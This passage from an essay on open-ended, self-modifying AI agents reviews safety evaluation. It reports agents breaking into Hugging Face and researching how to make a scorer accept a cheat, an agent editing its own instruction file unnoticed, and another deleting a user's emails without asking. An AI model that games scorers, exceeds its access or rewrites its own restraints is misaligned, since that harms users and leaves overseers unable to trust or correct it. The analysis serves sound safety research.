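Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, makes the last point more broadly in *Position Paper* (Minai, 2025). He argues that any "factory settings" for good behaviour could erode as an agent learns throughout its life, or that the agent could deliberately discard them. He concludes that the best people can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He also holds that a generally intelligent agent must have drives such as curiosity, because they make it act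 on its own and it could not succeed in a complex, hazardous and changing world without them. The worry about erosion doesn't depend on that claim, because an agent trained only on task rewards could lose its restraints in the same way.

Some recent incidents suggest that an agent's behaviour can drift without any change in its weights. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an agent running on a program called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file guiding its behaviour. Nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after the program shortened its context and dropped an instruction to ask first. These are second-hand accounts of single incidents, so they don't show how common such drift is.

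The experiment on a simulated island comes closer to a controlled measurement, although it measured skill, not safety. The notes from 30 hours of free activity made the agents better at some tasks, so an evaluator who tested only agents with blank notes would have underestimated what the same model could do a day or two later. To measure drift in safety, researchers could repeat the same safety tests every week on an agent that modifies itself and on a copy that doesn't. Sheth and colleagues call for benchmarks that follow a system over time in roughly this way, and say existing ones don't capture this kind of change.

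### When the evaluation is what the agents investigate

Evaluations can also fail because the agents study them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible to solve. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days on coordinated research into how to make the automatic scorer accept it.

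*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that the investigators concluded the agents broke in to understand how the scorer worked.

If that is right, the case may be evidence that risky investigation can serve a task. An agent that wants only a high score has a reason to find out how the scoring works, even if it has no interest in scoring for its own sake. Soares expects this sort of exploring from a machine without curiosity. The agents in Engländer and colleagues' tests behaved very differently, often ignoring a file that contained the solution, though they were different models in a different setting.

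The evidence about motive is limited, however. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk also called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack.

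Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training rewarded agents for exploring, or whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the second question among those METR wants independent researchers to examine. Until they can, outsiders can't tell whether the agents explored purely as a means to an end, from a habit of investigating that training had strengthened, or both. In any of these cases, removing a curiosity reward from future training might not prevent a similar attack.

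### What the safeguards give up

Designers can limit what an agent tries, what it aims for or how much it changes. Each limit prevents some open-ended learning and still leaves some risks in place.

| Safeguard | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded exploration | Discoveries beyond the boundary | The boundary may be in the wrong place |
| Human choice of goals | Speed, and goals that people wouldn't think of | The agent may pursue a harmless goal by harmful means |
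| Frozen weights | Lasting improvement of the model itself | Notes, tools and surroundings still change |

Bounded exploration can mean allowing only actions that the agent could probably undo, or only behaviour similar to what has already proved safe. The first rule would let a kitchen robot rearrange the plates but not crack an egg. The second would allow gradual progress but rule out sudden departures from earlier behaviour, which may lead to the most valuable discoveries. Both rules require the agent to know the consequences of an action before trying it, and an agent usually explores because it doesn't know them. Bounded exploration is therefore most useful where people understand the dangers well, or where a simulator is accurate enough for the agent to make its mistakes there first.

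Having people choose the goals addresses a different worry. An agent that chooses or reframes tasks because it enjoys them might prefer something useless or escape human control. This concerns Franceschelli and Musolesi more than the usual curiosity rewards do. They see little harm in those rewards, which could help agents find several ways to solve a problem. An agent that can't choose its own goals avoids the risk, but learns only as fast as people can supply goals. It may also still choose the means, as the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face after people had set their task.

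Freezing the weights keeps an evaluation valid for longer, since people use the same model that evaluators tested. But the agent can still change, because it can learn from its context or store skills outside the model, as Voyager did with its library of programs. Preventing the OpenClaw agent from adding to its own instructions would have required a further restriction, such as a file it could read but not edit. If designers also erased all notes and stored skills, the agent would be much easier to evaluate, but it would start every task with the same knowledge.

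A compromise is to let a system learn in stages. Designers could collect an agent's experience, train a new version on it in isolation, and repeat the safety tests before releasing that version. Sheth and colleagues suggest a related limit, a "complexity budget" on how much each product may differ from the last, so that people have time to understand the changes. Staged learning isn't continual in the strict sense, because the deployed agent can't use what it has learned until the next version. It can still be open-ended, since an observer could see new skills in every version, although they would appear more slowly. The delay depends mainly on the tests, which would have to expand along with the agent's skills and be hard for the agent to game.
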